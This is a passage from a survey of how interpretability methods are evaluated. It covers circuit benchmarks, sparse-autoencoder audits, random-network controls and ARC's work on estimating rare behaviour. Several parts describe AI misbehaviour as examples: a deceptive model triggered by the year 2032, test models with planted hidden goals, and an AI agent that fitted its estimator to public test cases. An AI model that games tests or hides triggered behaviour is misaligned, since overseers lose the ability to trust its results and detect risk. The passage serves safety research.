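The third response is to accept that one network can have many valid descriptions and to compare networks instead. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate whether two models implement equivalent algorithms, they make variants of each model by changing parts that do not matter for the task. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. The score is near 1 if the other model is at least as close as the variants about half the time, and 0 if the variants are always closer.

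Sun and Toneva first checked the method on networks built with known algorithms. They then applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the method is right, someone could study the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and apply the explanation to the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

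This avoids having to choose one description out of thousands, but the method can indicate that two models work alike without revealing how either works. Researchers also need to have found a circuit first, to know which parts do not matter. Models in the same family share their training data and much of their design, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. A useful control would be two models from one family that are known to solve the same task in different ways.

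Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that a unique explanation is unnecessary, since classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world differently but predict the same results. This comparison is reassuring only if the rival explanations make the same predictions in every case. Two circuits that match on ordinary prompts may predict different behavior under a jailbreak or after a developer edits one of the heads.

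### How much a passed test should count

The value of a test depends on how often a false explanation would pass it. In terms of odds,

odds after passing = odds before × (chance that a true claim passes) / (chance that a false claim passes)

If 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones pass a test, passing triples the odds that a claim is true, and failing divides those odds by seven, because 10% of true claims and 70% of false ones fail. In the XOR network, all 85 perfect circuits would pass the faithfulness test. If exactly one of them were correct and nothing else favoured any of them, each would have about a 1% chance of being the correct one, even with a perfect score.

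Controls help to estimate the chance that a false claim passes a test. If 2 out of 100 random sets of heads do as well as the proposed circuit, that chance is about 2% for random sets. But the most serious alternatives are usually circuits that are missing a backup component, or directions that combine two unrelated ones, and these pass far more often than random sets.

The factors below are rough judgements about the claim that a network normally uses a particular mechanism. Nobody has measured them.

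| Result | Factor by which to multiply the odds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An unrestricted map matches the algorithm | About 1 | Networks with random weights pass too |
| A circuit is faithful under one kind of ablation | 1 to 2 | Incomplete circuits can score as well |
| It stays faithful under several ablations and beats random sets of the same size | 2 to 4 | This excludes accidents of method but not close rivals |
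| A linear swap works on new words, fails in a random network and keeps later neurons in their normal range | 3 to 6 | This excludes memorised maps and the more obvious hidden pathways |
| The explanation correctly predicts surprising errors in advance, with controls | 5 to 20 | Few rival explanations predict the same errors |

Someone who gave a claim a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then saw two results that favored it by factors of 3 and 8 should raise the odds to 6 to 1, or 86%. The factors can be multiplied only if the tests have different weaknesses. For example, ten faithfulness scores from the same set of sentences provide little more evidence than one.

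In the indirect-object circuit, the evidence that the name mover heads copy names is strong because it comes from their attention, their weights and their direct effect on the output. The model's errors when two names are repeated also support the claim that it detects repetition, although a good guesser might have predicted them. The claim that the 26 heads are the whole mechanism is much weaker. The search for damaging sets counts against it, and Wang and colleagues never examined the MLPs in detail, even though the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP except the first.

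## Checking methods on networks whose workings are known

To estimate how often a false explanation passes a test, researchers need cases where the true explanation is known. Ordinary language models don't provide such cases. Even for the best-studied circuit, which GPT-2 uses to identify indirect objects, the description is incomplete, so a method that disagrees with it could be right. Researchers therefore build networks whose workings they already know and check whether a method finds them. They can also run the method on a network that has learned nothing, where it should find very little.

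### Compiling a program into a transformer

The surest way to know how a network works is to set its weights deliberately. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns short, readable programs into transformer weights. One such program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. In the compiled network, an MLP marks each position with 1 for an x and 0 for anything else, and an attention head averages the marks up to the current position. After "x a c x", the output is 0.5. The correct circuit is that MLP, that head and their connections, so anyone can check whether a method finds it.

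Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero and that none of the features are in superposition. A method could do well on these networks just by ignoring zeros, which would not help it on GPT-2.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues instead trained transformers by gradient descent to follow the compiled programs. They chose which heads and MLPs should carry out each step of a program. During training, they replaced the value of one step with its value on another input, made the matching swap in the heads and MLPs assigned to that step, and penalised any difference between the program's output and the network's.

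This penalty alone does not rule out hidden computation. Suppose the program is 3x + 2, and the network has one unit assigned to it and two spare units. The assigned unit could output 3x + 2 while one spare unit adds x and the other subtracts it. The answer is always right, and swapping the assigned unit's activation always has the predicted effect, but each spare unit still affects the output. Changing x from 1 to 5 in only the first spare unit raises the output by 4. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped activations in the spare parts and penalised any change in the output.

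The resulting collection, InterpBench, has 86 small networks, of which 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare five ways of finding circuits. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. The slow search that tests connections one at a time did best, but it was statistically tied with attribution patching with integrated gradients. That method averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs. The slow search also clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts it can switch off. Earlier comparisons, which mostly used circuits that people had found by hand, had not found a clear difference between the slow search and subnetwork probing.

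Plain attribution patching did poorly, perhaps partly because of the networks it was tested on. Gupta and colleagues found that the networks' gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until the networks followed their circuits perfectly. Such small gradients would cause a method that relies on a single gradient to fail, but ordinary models may not have this problem.

### A shared benchmark for circuits

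The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on the same tasks: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. It uses four language models with up to 8 billion parameters, plus one small network trained to follow a known indirect-object circuit.

Nobody knows the right circuit for the four language models, so the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The main score is the average distance between the circuit's faithfulness and a perfect 1, weighted by the width of each size range. Some results for the indirect-object task are below.

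| Method | Ranking of the planted circuit (higher is better) | Distance for GPT-2 (lower is better) | Distance for Qwen2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random importance scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Testing each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
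| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The two kinds of score often rank methods differently. Testing each connection separately gave the best circuits for GPT-2 but did worse than chance on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that it misses the effect of removing several connections together. Information flow routes, which link two parts when one's output resembles the other's input, did reasonably well on the planted circuit but produced unfaithful circuits for both language models. With only one planted circuit, differences of a few hundredths mean little, since assigning scores at random gave 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5.

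The distance score also depends little on how well small circuits perform, though these are the ones people can read. A method whose circuits recover nothing at 1% of the connections and everything from 2% upwards would have a distance of about 0.015, as good as the leading methods. By contrast, a method whose circuits recover nothing until they include every connection would score 0.75, about the same as random circuits.

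Later entries have mostly improved on scores that were already good. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for eight new circuit methods from three teams. One team kept only connections whose effects had a consistent sign across samples of the data, which lowered the distance for GPT-2 from 0.03 to 0.02. But on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 8B, that method's distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. The results include no scores on the planted circuit for the new methods, so they don't show whether the field has become better at finding the correct circuit.

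The benchmark's other half tests whether a method can locate a variable, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If a researcher replaces that 1 with the value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Distributed alignment search did best overall. On the easier science questions, swapping the answer in Gemma 2 2B worked 88% of the time with this search, 82% with selected entries of the residual stream and 70% with SAE features, averaged over layers. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features were no better for this purpose than the model's own coordinates.

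These scores also depend on whether the proposed algorithm is right. Even the best layer scored only 65% for the carried 1 in Llama 3.1 8B. The methods may have failed to find the variable, or the model may add without carrying, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to. In the shared task, Arad and colleagues report significant gains from non-linear maps. Because Sutter and colleagues used such maps to match an algorithm to random networks, these maps also need to be tested on random networks before the gains count as progress.

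### Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight at typical sparsity levels, although they reconstructed activations slightly worse than other types.

Two of those five wins now look doubtful. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the benchmark, which Chanin had helped to write. One of the two measures, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has wrongly learned to use gender to identify professions. Researchers remove the SAE features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. The other, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether removing the features for one class harms that class's probe more than the probes for other classes. When researchers removed 500 features,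 both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse.

Chanin also tested the measures on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features, using 35 SAEs with 4,096 entries each. He included an ideal SAE that contained the 4,096 most frequent features and detected them perfectly. On spurious correlation removal, the ideal SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features removed, SAEs whose dictionaries matched the true features better tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64).

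The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the original five. Sparse probing picks the few SAE features most useful for detecting a concept and trains a classifier on them. Chanin found that even this measure could not reliably distinguish variants of the same kind of SAE. On several other measures, training four Matryoshka variants from three random seeds gave a different top scorer for each seed.

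Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the known features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, of which about 20 were active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. TopK SAEs recovered 43%. The features they found were almost all common ones, which account for most of the variance.

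### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the normal models with three kinds of random network:

- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
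- the same, but with the trained tables that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers

As a further control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random list of numbers each time a token appeared, so even a repeated word such as "papers" had different numbers at each occurrence.

For each SAE, a language model labelled 100 randomly chosen features and then used the labels to judge whether the right tokens had been highlighted in new text. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In smaller models, random networks scored lower and the gap between trained and random networks was wider. Standard reconstruction scores were also often similar for trained and random networks.

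A random network can produce readable features because text is already sparse. If the input is Dz, where z says which few words or properties are present and D contains their directions, then multiplying by any matrix W gives

W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions change, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE can recover a feature for "papers" from a network that has never learned anything about papers. Heap and colleagues found some evidence in toy networks that a random MLP can also make its input look sparser, but they did not establish whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in transformers.

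### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model trained and randomised part of the SAE instead. One version had a decoder fixed at random directions, and another had a fixed random encoder. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for a BatchTopK SAE on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

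| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of one-feature probes | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test tries to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak. Labels for the soft-frozen features scored 0.88, and those for the fully trained SAE's features scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random versions match trained SAEs and that current measures can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

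The word "match" is too strong for these numbers. The headline comparison uses the best random version each time, and no single version comes close on every measure. Across all models and layers tested, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds per comparison, the remaining cases are weak evidence that the two are equal. An edit that changed nothing would also score about 0.5, since it would have no side effects. In the other layer and model tested, trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53, so a random version had little success to match.

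The soft-frozen version isn't very random either. A direction made of 0.8 times its random start and 0.6 times a real feature satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions are therefore the cleaner controls, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing.

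### What a failed control means

If trained and random networks get the same score, that score is no evidence that a method has found learned computation. But the method may still have found something that the score does not measure, as Heap and colleagues point out about their own results. They found a simple measure that did separate the networks. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in random networks mostly continued to respond to only one or a few. For example, one feature from a trained network responded to phrases about economic development, while one from an untrained network responded to the word "trainers".

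Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also favour SAEs. In one, label scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. In the other, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess than in random ones. Another possible defence is that SAE features are meaningful in groups rather than singly. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with probes that used five features each, and the best random version still came within 3–8% of the trained SAE. They add that this defence would undermine much of what people do with SAEs, because researchers usually label and steer features one at a time. Chanin accepts that the measures are poor but thinks more datasets and less random sampling could produce better benchmarks.

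### The limits of known answers

Success on an artificial network may not carry over to a real one. TopK SAEs recovered Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic features far better than other SAEs did, but on Gemma they had no such advantage over their random versions. Results also depend on the details of the synthetic data. Chanin found that the correlation between scores on spurious correlation removal and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable versions of his synthetic model. Synthetic activations are also usually built as sums of separate directions, so they can't be used to test how an SAE handles the circle of weekdays.

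Planted circuits have a similar problem. Each InterpBench network performs one task, and training discourages components outside the planted circuit from contributing, whereas GPT-2 has backup heads that take over when others fail. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple networks won't work on large ones. The tiny gradients suggest that this may not always hold, since a simple network can still be unusually hard for one method. The same doubt applies to language models with planted goals, which researchers use to test human and automated investigators.

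Developers can also tune a method to a benchmark. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set, with new names in the indirect-object sentences, but the models and tasks are public. A method can therefore still overfit to the four models, even if it doesn't overfit to particular sentences.

### A minimum set of checks

Before anyone relies on a new method's findings about a large model, its developers should show that it passes these checks:

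1. **A perfect answer gets the best score.** They should score the true circuit or dictionary on a network where they know it. If a worse answer wins, they need a different measure.
2. **The method finds planted answers.** It should recover circuits or features in networks built in at least two ways, and beat random guesses by more than its results vary between seeds.
3. **It finds much less in a random network.** The random weights should have the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and any feature or circuit that appears in both networks should not count as learned.
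4. **Its learned parts matter.** Developers should replace them with random ones, train everything else in the same way, and report the difference on each measure separately.
5. **It works on cases that its developers did not use.** They should fix the settings first, then let someone else choose the models, tasks and planted answers.

The fourth check requires a random circuit of the same size for a circuit method, and a random encoder and a random decoder for an SAE. All of this takes little compute by the field's standards. Most InterpBench networks took between one and eight hours to train on a single GPU, and each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about twelve. Gupta and colleagues suggest a harder test as future work, which is to plant many circuits in one network. If a method stayed accurate as the number of circuits and the size of the network grew, there would be much better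 reason to trust it on a model whose circuits nobody knows.

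## Measuring how much of a network has been explained

A method can find every planted circuit in a small network and still leave most of a large one unexplained. Scores such as loss recovered only measure how well a substitute reproduces the model's predictions, so a complete copy of the weights would score 100% without explaining anything. A measure of understanding also has to account for how much simpler the explanation is than the network.

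### The best-understood transformer

The best case so far is probably a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues explained in 2023. They trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, which is clock arithmetic with 113 hours instead of 12. There are only 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the network saw 30% of them in training. It first memorised those and failed on the rest, but after much more training it got almost all of the others right.

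An ordinary clock is enough to show the algorithm. Give each hour an angle of 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network represents the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(270° + 150°) = cos 270° · cos 150° − sin 270° · sin 150° = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5

sin(270° + 150°) = sin 270° · cos 150° + cos 270° · sin 150° = 0.87 + 0 = 0.87

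These are the cosine and sine of 60°. The network can use them to give each possible answer c the score cos(60° − 30°c). The right answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, so a small error could change the result. A second set of angles, at 150° per hour, also gives the right answer a score of 1 but gives its neighbours −0.87. When the network adds the two sets of scores, the right answer gets 2 and no other gets more than 1. With 113 hours, a single set of angles would leave a margin of only 0.0015 between the right answer and its neighbours, and the network used five sets.

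Nanda and colleagues found the same few frequencies in the network's weights, activations and output scores. Removing those frequencies ruined the network's answers, while removing the others did not make them worse.

Later work found two gaps in the explanation. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks and found that some used a different algorithm, which they named the Pizza, in contrast to the original Clock. The explanation therefore applies to particular networks, not to every network that learns the task. The second gap is that the formulas multiply sines and cosines, but a ReLU neuron can't multiply. Nanda and colleagues had shown that the neurons' activations closely fitted the right products, but they hadn't derived this from the weights. So even in the field's showcase example, the main nonlinear step went unexplained for more than a year. In 2024, Chun Hei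 Yip and colleagues explained the corresponding step in Pizza networks, where the neurons jointly approximate an integral and each one contributes something like a rectangle under a curve.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, using the explanation to prove that the network reaches some minimum accuracy. Running a small network on every input already proves its accuracy, so the explanation has to make the proof shorter. They tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Four numbers from 0 to 63 can form about 16.8 million sequences. A shorter proof sorts these into groups and checks only the worst case in each. If the worst case fails, the whole group counts as wrong.

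Suppose that the network gets 0.1% of sequences wrong, and that these errors are spread as evenly as possible over the groups.

| Groups to check | Sequences in each group | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million | 1 | 99.9% |
| 262,144 | 64 | 93.6% |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 0% |

Someone who understands the network can do much better. If they know that it fails mainly when the two largest numbers are close together, they can group those sequences together. If half of the sequences in each failing group really are errors, 4,096 checks guarantee an accuracy of 99.8%. These figures are illustrative, but Gross and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

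The main obstacle to the proofs was the accumulation of small errors that have no pattern. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points, and the explanation leaves out four terms that could each shift that lead by up to 3 points. The four would rarely all push in the same direction, but a proof has to allow for a shift of 12, so it can't guarantee that the right answer wins. A large language model has far more such terms.

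### Estimating behaviour without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for the best estimate instead of a guarantee. *Competing with sampling* explains that ARC reorganised its work in 2025 around outperforming random sampling. People usually measure how often a network is right by running it on random inputs and counting the correct answers. If its accuracy is about 95%, 10,000 runs will typically give an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the true value. ARC wants to use the weights to derive an estimate that is at least as close for the same amount of computation. It conjectures that such an estimate always exists, given suitable information about how the network acquired its weights, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

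The estimate has to be "mechanistic", which ARC has not managed to define formally. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives the rule of thumb that a mechanistic method never assumes unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to components, so if two neurons rise and fall together on 100 samples, the method may not assume that they do so in general.

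A single ReLU neuron shows what such a method can gain. If its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 100 random inputs would typically miss this by about 0.06. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to whole MLPs with random weights. Its method doesn't run the network on any inputs. It starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the average of each activation and how pairs of activations vary together. With more compute, it also tracks how groups of three or four vary together, which captures departures from a bell curve.

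In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked groups of four. Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of layers, the method beats sampling once the network is wide enough.

The results for rare events matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,700 samples. For events rarer than 1 in 5,700, that much sampling is less accurate than guessing zero. Their method had a typical error below 30% for events as rare as 1 in 570,000, and it was more accurate than every alternative they tried down to probabilities of about 1 in 50 million.

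But these networks were untrained, so they contained no learned mechanism to explain. In its summary, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. One idea is to treat trained weights as random draws from a more structured distribution, which would describe what training added. So far, ARC has reported some progress on trained two-layer MLPs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* also presents competitive estimators for several purely mathematical problems, including one about random logic formulas.

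Depth remains a problem even in untrained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random MLPs. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the networks had 32 layers in the first phase and 16 in the second. Both are well beyond the depth at which ARC's own method had started to underperform.

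ARC had also hoped to prove the stronger claim that a mechanistic estimate can always beat sampling by at least a little. The squared error of sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of samples, so the sum of these errors over all N grows without limit. The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the corresponding sum finite. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model disproved an idealised version of this conjecture, which makes the main version very likely false. The matching sampling principle is unaffected, because it only requires a mechanistic estimate to do as well as sampling. The result still matters because the stronger conjecture might have replaced the vague word "mechanistic" with a property that a computer could check.

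### Tiny networks that nobody fully understands

*AlgZoo* describes a collection of trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released to give ambitious researchers something concrete to work on. The family ARC has studied longest consists of recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the numbers one at a time and update a hidden state after each.

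| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | State of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Almost 100% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built a perfect network by hand, in which one neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and the other computes ReLU(x₀ − x₁), so the neuron with a positive value identifies the larger number. The trained network does nearly the same, but in some cases it weights the two numbers unequally by about one part in 2,048, so it fails only when the numbers are almost equal. ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate it as accurately.

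ARC also has a test for whether an understanding is complete, called surprise accounting. It counts one bit for each check that had an even chance of coming out right by luck. For the smallest network, checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights added 14 bits, and comparing the coefficients in four regions added another 4. Finding two pairs of coefficients equal to within one part in 2,048 added 22 bits, 11 for each pair, because 2,048 is 2¹¹. After that, nothing about the accuracy was surprising, so the total was 40 bits. ARC counts this as full understanding if training used at least 40 bits of optimisation to select the network. ARC considers it plausible that training used that many but has no exact figure, so the test is less objective than it looks from the arithmetic.

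In the 432-parameter network, ARC has explained 5 of the 16 neurons. One roughly tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Others track the largest number with one particular entry left out. When that entry is the largest, this gives the second-largest. The remaining 11 neurons are mostly too densely connected for this kind of analysis. ARC used the same idea to build a 99% accurate network by hand, but could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it.

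The open challenge is to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. The method has to work on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, so that a lucky guess for one doesn't count. The Alignment Research Center would regard success as a major breakthrough, and suggests that researchers need to find networks of this size easy before they can hope to explain models with billions of parameters.

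Tiny networks might be unusually hard to explain for their size, because each neuron does so much. That would make AlgZoo a less reliable guide to large models, although Cammarata found his smallest image classifiers about as readable as his largest. A successful estimate also might not help a person understand anything. ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but "perhaps not" interpretability.

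### How can 90% and 0.01% both be right?

*Media Monitor* reports that in October 2026 Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. He was responding to the claim that neural networks are already clean. The reported figure is a judgement without a stated unit, so nobody could check it by counting. It makes most sense by ARC's usual standard, under which understanding a mechanism means being able to work out from it how the network will behave.

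By that standard, Hilton's figure of 0.01% may even be too high. In a model with a trillion parameters, 0.01% is 100 million parameters, whereas the largest AlgZoo network that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32. Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job measures how many parts have a short description. Both figures could be right, just as a mechanic could name nearly every component of an engine without being able to calculate its power.

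A short description of each neuron leaves out most of the information needed to calculate how often a model will do something harmful. Suppose two neurons each activate on 1% of inputs, and the model does something harmful only when both are active. That happens on 1 input in 10,000 if the neurons are independent and 1 in 100 if they always activate together, but the descriptions of the neurons are the same in both cases. Winer similarly argues that no single neuron can be deceptive, so someone who examined a model one neuron at a time would approve every model. He wants to decompose models into "pieces that can't conspire against you", meaning simple pieces whose contributions are independent of each other.

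Explaining single prompts is also not enough to explain a whole network. For any one input, a ReLU network is a linear function, because each neuron is either on or off. ARC explained its 10-parameter network by checking each combination of on and off neurons. The 432-parameter network updates 16 neurons 10 times, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸. Most of these never occur, but a researcher who had explained a thousand of them would still not know what happens in the next one. A global explanation needs a rule for which local explanation applies to each input. An attribution graph takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it leaves out much of that rule.

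Small inaccuracies also build up when researchers join local explanations. If each of 20 steps preserves 95% of the relevant information and these fractions multiply, the whole chain preserves about 36%.

### What the unexplained part can hide

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of deep learning should not try to describe everything, since a complete description would be as large as the thing it describes. This is sensible advice for predicting average behaviour, but it is a problem for safety because even a good summary may leave out a rare and dangerous behaviour.

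*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. On today's inputs, the abnormal behaviour might be too rare to appear in any sample, but it could become common in 2032. Failures that don't depend on a date can escape testing too. If a model fails in 1 conversation in 10 million, a million test conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a failure, but a service with a billion conversations a day would have about 100 failures a day.

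Average scores for explanations can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose an explanation omits a behaviour that affects one token in a million. If leaving it out raises the loss on that token by 10, the average loss rises by 0.00001. In the earlier illustration of loss recovered, this would lower the score by about 0.0001 percentage points, which is far too little to notice. A score of 99.9% would therefore give no reassurance about rare behaviour without a reason to think the remaining 0.1% was harmless.

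ARC's long-term plan is to estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly. According to Winer, researchers would monitor training for structure as it appears in the weights, use it to improve the estimate, and then train the model until the estimated risk is acceptably low. The plan still needs estimators that work on trained networks and on realistic inputs, which people know only through large collections of examples. It also needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour. The estimator would have to be very hard to fool, because training would reward any change that lowered the estimate, even one that didn't lower the risk.

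### Can AI agents close the gap?

Much of the work of explaining a network is repetitive, so it suits AI agents. Language models already write most feature labels, and an automated auditor has sometimes uncovered a planted motive. OpenAI's model did more impressive research when it disproved ARC's conjecture by finding a counterexample. ARC's staff and visitors had by then spent about a person-year on the problem and were about to publish. Hilton and colleagues now think it was a mistake to spend that long on it, because they could have foreseen that AI might well solve such a formal problem soon. They have moved towards conceptual work, writing and infrastructure to prepare for still more capable systems.

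This success depended on a question with a precise answer. ARC checked the counterexample in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, so it did not have to trust the model that produced it. A request to explain a network has no such check. Agents told to beat random sampling could use quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which often do so by spreading the samples more evenly, but which reveal nothing about mechanisms. Agents may also cheat, intentionally or not. One entrant in ARC's contest, who left almost all of the research to AI agents, became suspicious of a sudden improvement, had a second model investigate, and learned that the first had fitted the estimator to the public test cases.

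People can therefore rely on some forms of automated explanation more than others. Compact proofs are the safest, because a computer can verify the bound no matter who found it. Numerical estimates are the next best, because researchers can compare them with very long sampling runs on networks the agents have never seen. Explanations in words are the hardest to check, and agents could produce them in enormous numbers, which makes independent tests more valuable than before. Suppose agents write 10,000 explanations, of which 100 are correct, and a test passes 90% of the correct ones and 2% of the others. Then 90 correct explanations and 198 false ones pass. A second test that is equally strict but has different weaknesses would leave about 81 correct explanations and 4 false ones.

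The 432-parameter network would be a good first target, because success is clearly defined and checking it takes little compute. A harder contest could use larger trained networks with hidden behaviours, triggered by patterns that the organisers know occur between once in a million and once in a billion inputs. The agents would have to estimate how often the behaviour occurs from the weights and training history, with too little compute to find the trigger by sampling. Some networks would contain no hidden behaviour, to catch agents that always report one. If agents could estimate these rates to within a factor of three, even for networks a thousand times larger, they would have made real progress on the part of the network that matters most for safety, even if no one could say what percentage of the network they had explained.

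## Comparing interpretability with simpler methods on practical tasks

Nobody knows how much of a large model researchers have explained, so many researchers now judge their methods by what those methods help people do. Someone who understands part of a model's internals should be able to catch a harmful request, change a behaviour or find a hidden flaw better than someone who doesn't look inside. A good score means little without that comparison, because a detector that finds 90% of harmful requests is of little use if simply prompting a model finds the same ones and more.

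Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this reasoning to SAEs in 2025. They had no list of a model's true features to check a dictionary against. But they reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with a task as hard as detecting a model that fakes good behaviour, they should already make some simpler task easier.

### Choosing a task that stands in for the goal

The most important safety goals concern future models, so nobody can test progress toward them directly. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind recommended working on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal. They choose a task only if success on it would change their minds about progress toward the real goal.

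Reconstruction error is a poor measure by this criterion. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's approach, Nanda recalls spending the first half of 2024 on such scores and learning little. If an SAE's unexplained variance falls from 20% to 15%, nobody can say which safety problem has become easier. Uncovering a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model is a better task, because auditing a real model would involve much of the same work. A falsifiable prediction can also serve as the task.

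Nanda's team also warns against optimising too hard for a proxy task. Suppose researchers build a lie detector and test it on transcripts in which the model writes "I should lie now" before lying. The detector could get a perfect score by recognising that sentence, and then miss every model that lies without writing it first. The team advises researchers to keep asking how success on the task could fail to reflect progress towards the goal, and to change the task when that happens. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

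### Running a fair comparison

Even with a good task, researchers can reach the wrong conclusion if they put more effort into the method they favour than into the alternatives. Four precautions reduce this risk.

1. **Fix the task first.** Researchers should choose the data, the score and the budget before they know which method does well.
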